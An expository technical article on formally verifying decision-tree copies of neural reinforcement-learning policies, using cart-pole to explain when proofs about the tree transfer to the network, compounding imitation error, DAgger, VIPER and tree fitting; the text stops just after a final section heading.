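# Verifying decision-tree copies of neural policies, and when the guarantees carry over to the network

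## What it means to verify a tree in place of a network

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to control a system by acting, receiving a numerical reward, and adjusting itself to collect more reward. The result is usually a neural network, a function with thousands of adjustable numbers or far more. The network may steer or balance very well, but nobody can tell from those numbers what it will do in an untested situation. Formal verification tries to answer such questions by proof, whereas testing only checks a sample of situations. Proofs about networks often require a lot of computation, so some researchers train a decision tree to imitate the network and then prove things about the tree. A decision tree selects an action through a short series of yes-or-no questions. The tree is a surrogate, a simpler policy that researchers analyse in place of the network.

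The tree is an imperfect copy of the network, so a proof about the tree may not hold for the network. How much the mismatch matters depends on which of the two controls the system, what kind of property the proof covers, and how long the controller has to run.

### Policies, runs and visited states

A policy is a rule that maps the observed state to an action. Demirović, Schilling and Lukina (2024), in *In Search of Trees*, define a state as a list of real numbers, each within fixed limits, and an action as one of a finite set. From a starting state, the policy gives an action, the environment produces the next state, and the process repeats. The resulting sequence of states is a run, which they call a "trace". The horizon, H, is the number of decisions in the run that a claimed property covers.

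The usual mathematical model for this is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward for each state, and the probabilities P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In cart-pole, the example used from here on, each action in a given state leads to exactly one next state, so only the starting state is random.

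A policy in control also determines which states come up, and how often. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, write this state distribution step by step. At step 0 all the probability sits on the start state. After that,

d_t(s) = Σ_{s′} P(s′, π(s′), s) · d_{t−1}(s′),

which adds up, over every state s′ the run might have been in, the chance of having been there times the chance that the policy's action there leads to s. Averaging d_t over the steps of the run gives the policy's state distribution. The policy π sits inside the formula, so a different policy generally produces a different distribution. A program that sorts X-rays has no influence on which X-ray comes next. A controller does, and a tree that lets a pole lean slightly further than the network would have let it soon meets states that the network seldom or never met.

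### Cart-pole

In cart-pole, a pole stands on a hinge on top of a cart that runs along a track. The controller receives four numbers, which are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. At each step it pushes the cart left or right. According to Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the documentation of the standard simulator, all four numbers start at random between −0.05 and 0.05. The run fails when the pole tips more than 12 degrees from vertical or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. Each step earns one point, up to a limit of 500 steps (200 in the older version, which much of the verification work still uses). Imperial College London's *Why CartPole?* lists a one-kilogram cart, a 0.1-kilogram pole, pushes of 10 newtons and fifty decisions a second, so a run of 200 steps lasts four seconds.

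The smallest tree that does anything has three nodes, one question and two leaves. Take this one as an illustration:

- Is the pole's angular velocity at least 0 (is it turning to the right, or not turning)?
- If yes, push right.
- If no, push left.

Suppose the cart is at rest in the centre and the pole leans 0.02 radians to the right, turning right at 0.03 radians per second. The tree's test is true, so the controller pushes the cart right, which swings the pole back to the left relative to the cart. With the constants above, that single push changes the angular velocity to about −0.26 radians per second. The test is now false, so the controller pushes left, and the angular velocity returns to about 0.04. The controller keeps alternating between its two leaves, and the pole stays roughly upright. But the tree uses neither the pole's angle nor the cart's position, so it doesn't correct a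 slow lean or a slow drift towards the end of the track.

A tree with the same three nodes can score well if its question is better chosen. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama trained a network on a variant in which the cart must also travel to the right, then used an algorithm called VIPER to copy the network into trees. One of those trees, with a single question and two leaves, matched the network's perfect score of 200. On the standard task, Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, got near-optimal scores with four leaves. Two of the paths in their tree are rules a person might have written: push left if the pole leans left and is turning left, and push right if it leans right and is turning right.

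### Why the tree is easier to check

All these trees are axis-aligned, meaning that every question compares one state variable with one threshold. Follow a path from the top of such a tree to a leaf and collect the answers. Each answer is an upper or lower limit on a single variable, and where two answers limit the same variable on the same side, only the tighter one counts. What remains, as Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, spell out, has the form

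s₁ ≤ x₁ ≤ t₁ and s₂ ≤ x₂ ≤ t₂ and so on through the variables.

The states that reach a given leaf form a box, which may be unbounded in some directions. A tree with L leaves therefore divides the state space into L non-overlapping boxes, and the policy takes the same action throughout each box.

*Interpretability via Model Extraction*, a companion paper by the same three authors (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017), copies a cart-pole controller into a seven-node tree. The tree pushes right when the pole's velocity is at least −0.286 and its angle is at least −0.071, and left otherwise, so these two thresholds fully describe its behavior. It scored 152.3 out of 200. The rule is lopsided, which the paper attributes to the state distribution. In the simulation, the cart tends to move left at first, so the controller had met comparatively few states in which the cart was moving right.

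Some requirements can be checked almost mechanically by testing whether boxes overlap. Suppose the three-node tree above must never push left while the pole leans more than 0.1 radians to the right and is turning right. The tree pushes left only in the box where angular velocity is below 0, and the forbidden states form a box where it is above 0. The boxes do not overlap, which proves that the tree meets the requirement in all of the infinitely many possible states. If the requirement did not include "and is turning right", the boxes would overlap, and a state with a lean of 0.15 radians and an angular velocity of −0.1 would be a counterexample.

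A standard network is piecewise linear, so like a tree it divides the state space into regions, but the regions are typically far more numerous and their edges run at all angles. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) note in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that checking even a single decision of such a network is NP-hard. This means that a method that was fast on every network would also give fast methods for a very large family of problems for which nobody has one. NP-hardness describes the worst case without establishing how long it takes, and many individual networks can be checked quickly.

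Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama took five states from the video game Pong and asked how far each could shift before the controller's action changed. Answering this took under three seconds per state for a 769-node tree. For a network trained on the same game, Reluplex, a verifier from 2017, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Marzari and colleagues report that newer tools, which bound a network's output instead of solving for it exactly, scale considerably better, so the comparison probably overstates today's difference in speed for questions about one decision.

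### One decision or a whole run

Marzari and colleagues divide the field into step-wise and multi-step verification. Step-wise verification is the easier kind and concerns single decisions. It checks whether the policy picks a bad action anywhere in a given set of states, which requires no knowledge of what happens next. Multi-step verification checks whether any run can reach a bad state. This depends on the policy and the environment in closed loop, because each action changes the state on which the next action depends. Most of the tools in their survey are step-wise.

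The three-node tree shows why proofs about individual steps are not enough. It provably never pushes left when the pole leans right and is turning right, but that proof does not rule out the cart drifting off the track at step 150.

A multi-step proof has to follow a whole set of states through time, which requires a dynamics model, a mathematical description of how the environment responds to actions. The tree's boxes help here too, because cutting the set of possible start states along the tree's thresholds gives pieces that each have a single known action. The verifier moves each piece forward one step under its action, then cuts again. A network has no such thresholds to cut along, so verifiers enclose the possible outcomes in a larger set that is easier to handle, and carry the excess into the next step. The survey's representative method for networks in closed loop becomes more conservative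 as the horizon grows. Eventually the enclosure can include states where the pole has fallen, even if no real run reaches them.

Trees reduce this difficulty but don't remove it, because the number of pieces grows with each cut and the physics usually has to be approximated too. VIPER's cart-pole proof used a linear approximation of the dynamics and covered ten steps, a fifth of a second at the standard rate. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) covered many more steps, but none of the cart-pole trees it tested with near-maximal scores passed verification for the full 200, and one passed for only 27. These failures show that a high average score doesn't guarantee that a tree will pass verification. They don't show that the pole falls, because the verifier encloses the possible outcomes in larger sets.

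### Which controller runs

Researchers put verified trees to two different uses, and a proof is worth very different things in each.

One use of a verified tree is to replace the network as the system's controller. Vos and Verwer want trees for this purpose, and Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama mostly do too. The proof then applies to the controller that runs, so it doesn't matter how well the tree copies the network. A tree that copies it badly is still a safe controller if it provably keeps the pole up. The proof may still not hold for the real system if the dynamics model is wrong or the system starts in a state the proof did not cover.

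The other use keeps the network in control and studies the tree in its place. Bastani, Kim and Bastani argue for this in both of their 2017 papers, because a simple model in control often performs worse. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) is a more ambitious example. Farooq and Iqbal copied the networks that steer small teams of simulated drones into trees, checked the trees for collisions and other faults, and offered the results as evidence about the networks. This requires an extra step, here called transfer, from a property of the tree to a statement about the network. Transfer can fail because once the network chooses an action that the tree would not have chosen, its run can leave the set of states that the proof covered.

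The VIPER paper gives a small example of a verification result that did not carry over from the tree to the network. For a simplified Pong, the verifier found that the extracted tree could miss the ball when the ball started near the edge of the screen. The original network did not have this fault, but the paper notes that there was no way of knowing whether it had others. The researchers repaired the tree and proved that it never loses, but this proof did not verify the network.

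### Every start, or nearly every run

What the proof promises also comes in two kinds. König and colleagues write the strict one as

for all s₀ in S₀ and all t ≤ n: s_t is in S_safe.

For cart-pole, S₀ is the set of start states whose four variables all lie between −0.05 and 0.05, S_safe is the set of states with the pole within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the center, and n is the horizon. The property must hold from every state in S₀, however unlikely.

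The weaker guarantee is that the probability of reaching a bad state within H steps is at most δ. It requires a probability distribution over starting states, and it allows some of those states to lead to failure. Farooq and Iqbal's collision result is of this type. With the drones placed at random on a grid, their model gave a collision probability of 0.3%, below the permitted 1%.

The strict guarantee, which covers every start, is better for a tree that replaces the network, but the weaker one, which limits the probability of failure, has an advantage when the network stays in control. The strict guarantee breaks if the network departs from the tree on even one run and that run fails, and sampling cannot rule out such a run when the starts form a continuum. The weaker guarantee leaves room for some differences. If the tree's failure probability is at most 0.3% and the limit is 1%, the network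 also stays within the limit as long as fewer than 0.7% of runs contain a step where the two differ.

Whether a guarantee proved for the tree carries over to the network depends on how closely the tree copies the network. This is usually measured by fidelity, the share of a stated set of states on which the two choose the same action. The disagreement rate, ε, is one minus fidelity. Farooq and Iqbal report an average fidelity of 97.9% on 20,000 examples held out from training, so ε is 2.1%. At that rate, the tree and the network would disagree about four times in a 200-step run, if the run visits states in the same proportions as the test set.

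Some disagreements also matter more than others. In their cart-pole experiment, Bastani, Kim and Bastani compared two ways of fitting a tree of at most 31 nodes to the same controller. One tree agreed with the controller on 86.8% of test states and the other on 83.8%. When the trees controlled the cart, the first scored 190 out of 200 and the second 35.6. Fidelity gives a wrong push near the upright position, which the next push can undo, the same weight as a wrong push when the pole is about to fall. It is also measured only on the test states, and a tree that has begun to let the pole fall may reach states far from any of them.

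## Collecting training data when imitation errors compound

To fit a tree, researchers need example states, each paired with the action the network takes there. The simplest method is behaviour cloning, in which researchers let the network control the system for several runs, record every state and action, and fit the tree to the recording as an ordinary classification problem. The tree therefore learns only from states the network visits, but it visits different states once it is in control. This difference between the states in a policy's training data and the states it meets when it acts is called covariate shift.

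One wrong push can move the pole into a state that few recorded runs contain. The tree had little training data for that state, so it is more likely to push wrongly again. This buildup of error over a run is called compounding error. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that it can make the performance lost to imperfect imitation grow with the square of the horizon, T.

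### The quadratic bound

Suppose each step of a run receives a penalty between 0 and 1. In cart-pole, the penalty is 1 if the run has already failed and 0 otherwise, so the total penalty is the number of points missed out of 200.

Let ε_t be the chance that the tree and the network choose different actions at step t of a run that the network controls. The average of ε_t over the T steps is the disagreement rate ε, counted on the network's visits. Now put the tree in control, with the same start and the same random events. The two runs are identical up to the first disagreement, so the chance that the first disagreement comes at step t is at most ε_t. The training data give no assurance about what the tree does after that, so assume the worst, which is that every remaining step costs 1. Counting step t itself, T − t + 1 steps remain. The tree's extra cost is at most

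Σ_t ε_t · (T − t + 1) ≤ T · Σ_t ε_t = T · Tε = T²ε.

With T = 200 and ε = 0.001, or 99.9% fidelity, the bound is 200² × 0.001 = 40 points out of 200. The network's runs contain 0.2 disagreements on average, so at most one run in five contains any, and a run that goes wrong at the first step can lose all 200 points. If disagreements are equally likely at every step, the bound falls to about 20 points, because later disagreements leave fewer points to lose. At the newer limit of 500 steps, the same fidelity gives a bound of 250 points out of 500.

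When ε is 1/T or more, the bound is at least as large as the whole score, so it gives no information. For 200 steps, this happens at a fidelity of 99.5% or lower. A tree with the 2.1% disagreement rate that Farooq and Iqbal measured for their drone controllers would have a bound of 840 points, although the whole score is only 200.

T²ε is a worst case, but some problems come close to it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. It is trained with the correct previous item as input, but in use it receives its own last prediction. With an error rate of 0.001 in training, their formula gives about 17.7 expected mistakes over 200 predictions, compared with 0.2 if the errors were independent.

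### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy is to train the learner on states that the learner itself reaches. They call the method DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Applied to a tree and a network, it goes like this:

1. Run the network, record its states and actions, and fit a first tree.
2. Put the tree in control and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the network which action it would take in each of those states.
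4. Add these labelled states to all the earlier data and fit a new tree to the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, then keep the tree that does best in validation.

In an optional variant, the network makes some of the decisions in step 2, a smaller share each round. This stops a poor early tree from filling the data with states that later trees will never reach.

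The three-node cart-pole tree from earlier ignores the cart's position. If the network always keeps the cart near the centre, its recordings contain no states near the end of the track, so they give no reason for a tree fitted to them to test position. When the tree takes control and the cart drifts outwards, DAgger records those states along with the pushes the network would have made there. A larger tree can then learn to push the cart back towards the centre.

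DAgger is awkward with a human teacher. Wang and Kantor (2026), in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, note that constant switching between learner and expert makes the robot oscillate and makes it hard for a person to give sensible corrections. A network teacher avoids these problems because it can label any recorded state afterwards with very little computation. DAgger is therefore close to ideal for copying a network into a tree, and VIPER is built on it.

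### What DAgger guarantees

The improved bound needs two quantities. One is the disagreement rate ε, now counted on the tree's own visits. The other is u, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost of the run if the network makes every later decision. Ross and colleagues prove that the tree's extra cost is at most

uTε.

The proof replaces the network with the tree one decision at a time. For each t from 1 to T, it compares a run in which the tree makes the first t decisions and the network makes the rest with a run in which the tree makes only the first t − 1. The two runs differ in which policy makes decision t. If the tree and the network agree at that step, the expected costs are equal; otherwise they differ by at most u. These T comparisons connect the all-network run to the all-tree run, and the chances of disagreement in them add up to Tε.

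If the network can recover from any wrong push while losing at most 2 points, then with T = 200 and ε = 0.001 the tree loses at most 2 × 200 × 0.001 = 0.4 points, compared with the bound of 40 for behaviour cloning.

But u has to cover every state the tree might reach, including critical states, where a wrong action loses many points, such as a pole at 11 degrees and falling. If the tree can reach such a state early in the run, u is of order T. With u = 200, the bound is 40 points again and no longer favors DAgger. u is also large if the network has never learned to recover from the states the tree strays into, even though its labels are easy to get.

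The bound is pessimistic when critical states are rare, because it treats every disagreement as if it were as harmful as the worst one. To address this, VIPER gives more weight in training to states where a wrong action does more harm.

Ross and colleagues prove that DAgger finds a tree with a small ε on its own visits under a "no-regret" assumption. A method has no regret if its policies' average loss across rounds, with each policy measured on the states it produced, approaches that of the best single policy chosen afterwards with knowledge of the states from every round. Refitting to all the data has this property when the loss is strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped as a function of the policy's parameters. The number of rounds needed then grows roughly in proportion to uT, and the total extra cost is at most uTε_N plus a constant, where ε_N is the loss of that best single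 policy on the collected states.

Decision trees fit this assumption badly. The usual algorithms choose one question at a time, and a small change in the data can change the first question and therefore the whole tree. So the theorem does not directly cover DAgger with an ordinary tree-fitting routine. Even where it applies, it guarantees only one good policy in the sequence, not necessarily the last, which is why step 5 keeps the best. ε_N also can't be small if no tree of the permitted size imitates the network well.

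### The racing and platform games

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person steered a kart around a track floating in space, where a bad turn drops it off the edge. The learner was a linear function of a shrunken screen image and updated the steering five times a second. Each of 20 rounds added one lap, or about 1,000 examples.

Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, because the person's laps were all similar and contained few examples of recovering from mistakes. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which gradually mixes learned policies into the expert's, the kart still fell off the track about twice a lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

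In Super Mario Bros. the teacher was a planning program that had access to the game's internal state and could simulate the future exactly. The learner received only features of the screen. Each round added 5,000 examples. Stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, and DAgger's learner travelled 2,980 units on average, or 3,030 when the planner made some of the decisions in the early rounds. Behaviour cloning levelled off well below that. Its learner often got stuck against an obstacle, because the planner always jumped from a distance and the training data therefore had no examples of getting free from right beside one.

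The third test was handwriting recognition, where the learner reads a word letter by letter and uses its previous guess to help predict the next one. DAgger got 85.5% of letters right, compared with 83.6% for training with the correct previous letter always supplied. The gain is small because a wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input, whereas a wrong action in the two games changes nearly everything the learner sees next.

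These results are good evidence that the states a learner visits can provide useful training data that the expert's states lack. They don't show that behaviour cloning always has this problem, and later theory gives conditions under which it doesn't.

### When behaviour cloning is enough

The T²ε bound treats the disagreement rate ε as given. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) instead asked how many recorded runs a learner needs, and found that behaviour cloning can avoid the quadratic growth in T.

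Their version uses the logarithmic loss. The learner assigns a probability to each action, and its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the action the network took. A tree can do this if each leaf holds probabilities. For a deterministic network and n recorded runs, the extra cost is, with high confidence, at most a constant times

R · log|Π| / n,

where R is the largest total reward a run can earn and |Π| is the number of policies from which the learner chooses. The horizon enters only through R. In cart-pole R equals T, so the loss in points grows in proportion to the horizon, and the share of the score that is lost stays the same.

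Let ρ be the probability that a run contains at least one disagreement. The loss is zero in a run without disagreements and at most R in any other run, so the average loss is at most Rρ. Foster and colleagues also show that ρ is the same whichever policy is in control. As before, the two runs are identical until the first disagreement, so if one contains a disagreement, the other does too. A learner can therefore estimate ρ from the network's runs, and covariate shift does not affect the estimate.

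This result seems to leave little room for DAgger to improve on it. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two states and two actions in which no method does better than order T/n, even if it can query the expert. But the result requires the policy to use the same rule at every step, or at least to share parameters across steps, which a tree does. It also requires the set of candidate policies to contain the network itself, an assumption known as realizability.

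Their experiments met this condition by design, since the imitator had the same architecture as the expert. The imitator's shortfall did not grow with the horizon on a simulated walking figure or the Atari game Beamrider, but it did on a task of closing nested brackets in the right order, where longer sequences need a more complex expert.

Foster and colleagues also describe a case in which querying the expert helps for a reason unrelated to the horizon. The expert's first action follows a very complicated rule, but a simple second action can repair any mistake. Behaviour cloning has to learn the complicated rule, while DAgger can get the first action wrong and learn the repair. They call the example somewhat contrived, but a small tree may well be in a similar position, unable to copy everything the network does but able to learn how to recover.

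### When the tree cannot represent the network

Realizability almost never holds for a small tree, because a few axis-aligned splits can only approximate the network's slanted boundaries in steps. Researchers call this misspecification, and collecting more recordings does not fix it.

Foster and colleagues show that the quadratic growth returns if even the best available policy disagrees with the network at a rate of ε on the states the network visits. The bound for ordinary behaviour cloning then again contains a term of order RTε, which is T²ε in cart-pole, and this is tight in general. They also prove a guarantee without the extra factor of T, but it uses a stricter measure of misspecification, which is infinite for any deterministic tree that disagrees with the network in a nonzero share of runs. The guarantee can therefore only help trees whose leaves hold probabilities.

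Choosing a tree by its per-step disagreement rate can also favour the wrong one. Suppose runs last 200 steps. Tree A disagrees with the network exactly once in every run, a rate of 0.5%. Tree B disagrees at every step in 1% of runs and never in the others, a rate of 1%. Any method that minimises the per-step rate picks A. But if a single disagreement can ruin a run, B is far better, because only 1% of its runs contain a disagreement, while all of A's do.

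Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, prove that any method that adds up a loss over single steps, including online methods like DAgger, can return a policy whose error is of order T times that of the best available one, where T is the number of steps in a run. They measure error over whole runs. For a deterministic expert, this error is, up to constant factors, the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert at least once in a run. At T = 200, if the best tree departs from the network in 0.1% of runs, the fitted tree might depart from it in about 20%, ignoring constants.

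The recordings do contain enough information to avoid this. Rohatgi and colleagues point to an estimator that stays within a constant factor of the best policy, but it is impractical to compute. They also show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can bring the factor close to a constant for linear models that generate sequences. This result doesn't cover decision trees, so an efficient method for small trees remains possible. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) defines a policy's misspecification as the probability that it deviates from the expert at any time in a run, and tree B does better on that measure.

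Misspecification also changes which states are worth learning from. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) compare the expert to someone walking a tightrope that the learner can't walk. The learner may be unable to reach the expert's states, or may reach them but be unable to carry on as the expert would. For example, a network might let the cart run almost to the end of the track and bring it back with precisely timed pushes. A four-leaf tree that can't time those pushes should stay near the centre, so any leaf it uses to copy the network near the end is wasted.

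They recommend training on states that the best policy within the learner's reach would visit. Nobody knows that policy beforehand, so they add data from other, less skilled policies that the learner could follow. They prove that this helps when the added data cover the best policy's states well enough. Their algorithm learns by trial and error from those states, whereas DAgger copies the expert's labels. DAgger collects states that the tree has reached, but the expert's labels there may be the first steps of a manoeuvre that the tree can't finish.

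Unlimited questions to the network would not always remove the difficulty. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a theorem by Jia and colleagues (2024) that when the expert lies outside the learner's class, the number of questions to the expert, or of simulated steps, grows exponentially with the horizon in the worst case, even if the expert also reveals how good each action is. Practical problems usually have more structure than these worst cases, but a guarantee has to include that structure as an explicit assumption.

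### Continuous actions

Everything so far assumes a short list of possible actions, so that the tree can match the network exactly in most states. Many controllers instead output a number, such as a steering angle or a motor torque. A tree with one fixed number in each leaf will almost never match such a controller exactly, so the disagreement rate is close to 1 and the bounds above are useless. A useful bound must account for how far apart the two actions are and whether the system damps or amplifies the difference.

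Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that the difference can grow exponentially even in systems that look safe. They assume a strong form of stability. Take two runs with states x and x′ and actions a and a′. For some constant C and some ρ below 1 (a decay rate here, unrelated to the chance of disagreement), the runs satisfy

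‖x_{t+1} − x′_{t+1}‖ ≤ Cρ^t ‖x_1 − x′_1‖ + Σ_{k≤t} Cρ^{t−k} ‖a_k − a′_k‖.

The effect of any disturbance shrinks by a factor of ρ at each step, so with ρ = 0.9, about 12% of it is left after 20 steps. This condition holds both when the system runs without feedback and when the expert controls it.

Even so, on some problems of this kind, every smooth, deterministic imitator that learns only from the expert's runs can have an error at least proportional to 1.05^T times the error on the training states, up to a ceiling. For T = 200, that factor is about 17,000. If the system is unstable without control, the factor is 2^T and the bound holds for every kind of policy.

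The trouble comes from not knowing the dynamics. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a one-variable system where the next state is the current state times a number of known size but unknown sign, plus the action. Suppose the size is 1.1 and the policy's action is k times the state. Each step then multiplies a deviation by either 1.1 + k or −1.1 + k. With k = −1 these factors are 0.1 and −2.1, so the policy shrinks deviations quickly in one system and more than doubles them in the other. No value of k shrinks deviations in both. In the full construction, the learner can't tell from the expert's runs which system is the real one.

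A tree's output jumps at its thresholds, so the 1.05^T result for smooth imitators does not cover it, though this does not make trees safe. The 2^T result does cover trees, but it needs a state with many variables, at least 48 for a horizon of 200. Both results concern learning from the expert's runs alone, so neither applies to DAgger. The 1.05^T result also no longer holds if the learner knows the dynamics and can restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable. Anyone who intends to prove something about whole runs needs a dynamics model anyway, and can use it at this stage too.

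The same paper also shows that a smooth behaviour-cloned policy has an error that grows only in proportion to T if the expert stabilises the system and its runs are spread widely enough over the states around its usual path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) recommends one way to get this spread, which is to add random noise to the expert's actions as the system executes them, so that the recordings include recoveries from small errors. It argues that in unstable systems, changing the learning algorithm alone is generally not enough and the data have to change.

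### A test in robotics

Robot controllers trained by imitation often predict a short sequence of actions and carry out several of them before looking at the scene again. This open-loop execution tends to raise success rates even though the robot reacts more slowly. A common explanation is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to compound. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, August 2026) tested that explanation on a simulated task of picking up a table leg and screwing it into a table top.

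They reasoned that if compounding error is the main cause, reducing it should make short open-loop stretches the best choice. They reduced it by using more demonstrations, from 100 up to 1,000, and a DAgger variant in which a person marks when a failing run needed help and the expert takes over from there. They ran three rounds of the DAgger variant, adding 40 corrections in each.

With 100 demonstrations from an expert program that acted only on what the robot could currently see, the policy did best when it carried out four actions before observing again. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 changed the best number of actions only slightly. The DAgger variant also changed it slightly for this expert, but not noticeably for an expert whose actions depended on hidden memory, such as how long it had already paused. The type of expert had a much larger effect. On all four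 simulated tasks, policies trained on experts without hidden memory did best when they observed again after every action or nearly so, while policies trained on human demonstrations did best with more actions between observations.

So compounding error explains only a modest part of the benefit of open-loop execution, at least on the one task where Zeng and colleagues tested it. Reducing it could still raise success rates overall. The result with 100 demonstrations is more relevant to tree extraction because it shows that compounding error has a clear effect when data are scarce. A network that maps the current state to an action has no hidden memory, so the stronger cause in this study is absent unless the network remembers earlier states or receives inputs that the tree does not.

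### Whose states to sample

A reasonable rule is to sample the states of whichever controller will run.

If the tree will replace the network, DAgger is the method to use. It collects states first from the network's runs and then from the tree's own runs, and the network labels them. A useful check is to start the network from a sample of the states the tree reaches and measure how often it recovers. If it usually recovers, u is small and its labels are good training data. If it doesn't, copying the network more closely won't help the tree recover, so the tree has to learn to avoid those states.

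If the network will stay in control and the tree is only for analysis, the network's own runs are the right source of training data. Any claim about the network depends on the probability that the tree and the network disagree at least once in a run, which can later be used to bound the network's failure probability. Only the states up to the first disagreement affect this probability, and the network visits all of them. States that the tree reaches after it has gone wrong don't affect it, and fitting them can use up leaves that a small tree needs for the states that do. For the same reason, the share of runs without any disagreement is a better criterion for choosing between candidate trees than the share of matching steps.

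Adding noise is useful when the network's runs are few or nearly identical, and especially when actions are continuous. In cart-pole, this would mean occasionally executing the opposite push and recording how the network responds. Too little noise adds nothing new, and too much produces states that neither controller would reach. Wang and Kantor estimate a suitable amount from the spread of the learner's predicted actions. Their method did as well as the best fixed noise level in two simulated reaching tasks, without a search over levels.

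The disagreement rate between the tree and the network should be measured on fresh runs of the controller that will be deployed, whatever data the tree was trained on. DAgger's accumulated data mix states visited by the network with states visited by each successive tree, so a rate measured on them isn't the rate for any one controller.

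## Fitting a tree small enough to check

Once every collected state has a label, an algorithm fits a tree to the data. Each leaf adds a box for the verifier to examine, so the tree should have few leaves while still controlling the system well.

### Greedy fitting

Most of this work uses CART (classification and regression trees), an algorithm from 1984. CART starts with all the labelled states in one group, tries every variable and threshold, and keeps the question that leaves the two resulting groups least mixed. It then splits each of those groups in the same way until it reaches a size limit or each group contains only one action. A common measure of mixing is the Gini index, which Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019), in *MoËT*, define as

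G = 1 − Σ_a p_a²,

where p_a is the share of the group labelled with action a. For 100 cart-pole states, half labelled left and half right, G is 0.5. If a question splits them into one group with 40 lefts and 10 rights and another with the reverse, G falls to 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32 in each.

CART never looks ahead and never revises an earlier question, so it can produce a tree far worse than the best one of the same depth. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) includes a task where, roughly, one action is right if two variables are both high or both low, and the other action is right otherwise. Splitting on either variable alone leaves each group with about half of each action, so the first question the tree needs brings almost no gain in G. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 1, a greedily fitted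 tree of depth 3 scored 0.34, while the best tree of that depth scored 1.00.

CART also gives every labelled state the same weight, however much depends on the action there. VIPER changes this.

### VIPER, line by line

VIPER is DAgger with one added step. It uses the network's action values. Q(s, a) is the total reward from state s onwards if the system takes action a now and the network makes every later decision, and V(s) is the total if the network makes the current decision too. The gap

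w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

is the most that one wrong action in s can cost. The u in DAgger's bound is the largest such gap in any state. The algorithm of Bastani and colleagues then runs as follows:

1. Run the current policy M times (the network in the first round, the latest tree after that), then label and store the visited states as in DAgger.
2. Draw a training set from the whole collection, picking each state with probability proportional to w(s).
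3. Fit a tree to that training set with CART, and put this tree in control for the next round.
4. After N rounds, return the tree that does best in validation.

Step 2 is the new one. Suppose a wrong push loses 1 point when the pole is nearly upright and 147 points when it is at 11 degrees and falling. The second state is then 147 times as likely to enter the training set, so CART chooses its questions mainly to get the action right in such states. States where no action loses any points never enter the training set.

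Some training methods, such as the widely used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjust action probabilities directly, so the resulting networks have no action values. For these networks, Bastani and colleagues replace Q with the logarithm of each action's probability. The resulting weight measures how strongly the network favours its chosen action, which need not match how many points depend on the choice. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) instead weights states by the margin between the network's two highest action scores. The two weightings are identical when there are only two actions, but can rank states differently when there are more. Results labelled "VIPER" in different papers may therefore use different weightings.

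### What the theorem covers

The theory concerns Q-DAgger, a more general method in which the learner need not be a tree. Let ℓ(π) be the average of V(s) − Q(s, π(s)) over the steps of a run that π controls. This is the reward that π's own actions lose, per step. Lemma 2.1 of the VIPER paper states that for any policy π,

T · ℓ(π) = J(π) − J(π*),

where π* is the network and J is minus the expected total reward. The right-hand side is the number of points lost by putting π in control. DAgger's proof, which replaces the network one decision at a time, shows why this is an equality. Each replacement costs exactly V(s) − Q(s, π(s)) on average, and DAgger's bound is looser because it charges u for every disagreement.

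Theorem 2.2 says that after enough rounds, and with any chosen level of confidence below certainty, at least one of the policies π̂ from those rounds satisfies

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + T·ε_N + Õ(1).

As in DAgger's bound, ε_N is the loss of the best single policy on the states from all N rounds, and Õ(1) is a constant up to logarithmic factors. The loss in a state is w(s) multiplied by a convex upper bound on the disagreement, which is 1 if the actions differ and 0 if they match. DAgger's corresponding term is uTε_N. The new bound still includes the harm from wrong actions, through ε_N, but only critical states have a large weight.

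The number of rounds needed is on the order of ℓ_max²T², where ℓ_max is the largest possible loss in one state. In cart-pole, both ℓ_max and T can be 200, which gives 1.6 billion rounds before constants and logarithms. VIPER's Pong experiment used 80 rounds.

More importantly, the theorem assumes a convex loss, as DAgger's guarantee does, and Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that decision trees don't have one. The theorem therefore doesn't cover VIPER's trees, and using them is a heuristic. The lemma applies to them, but it only relates two ways of measuring the same shortfall and doesn't guarantee that the shortfall is small.

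### A closer copy that earns less

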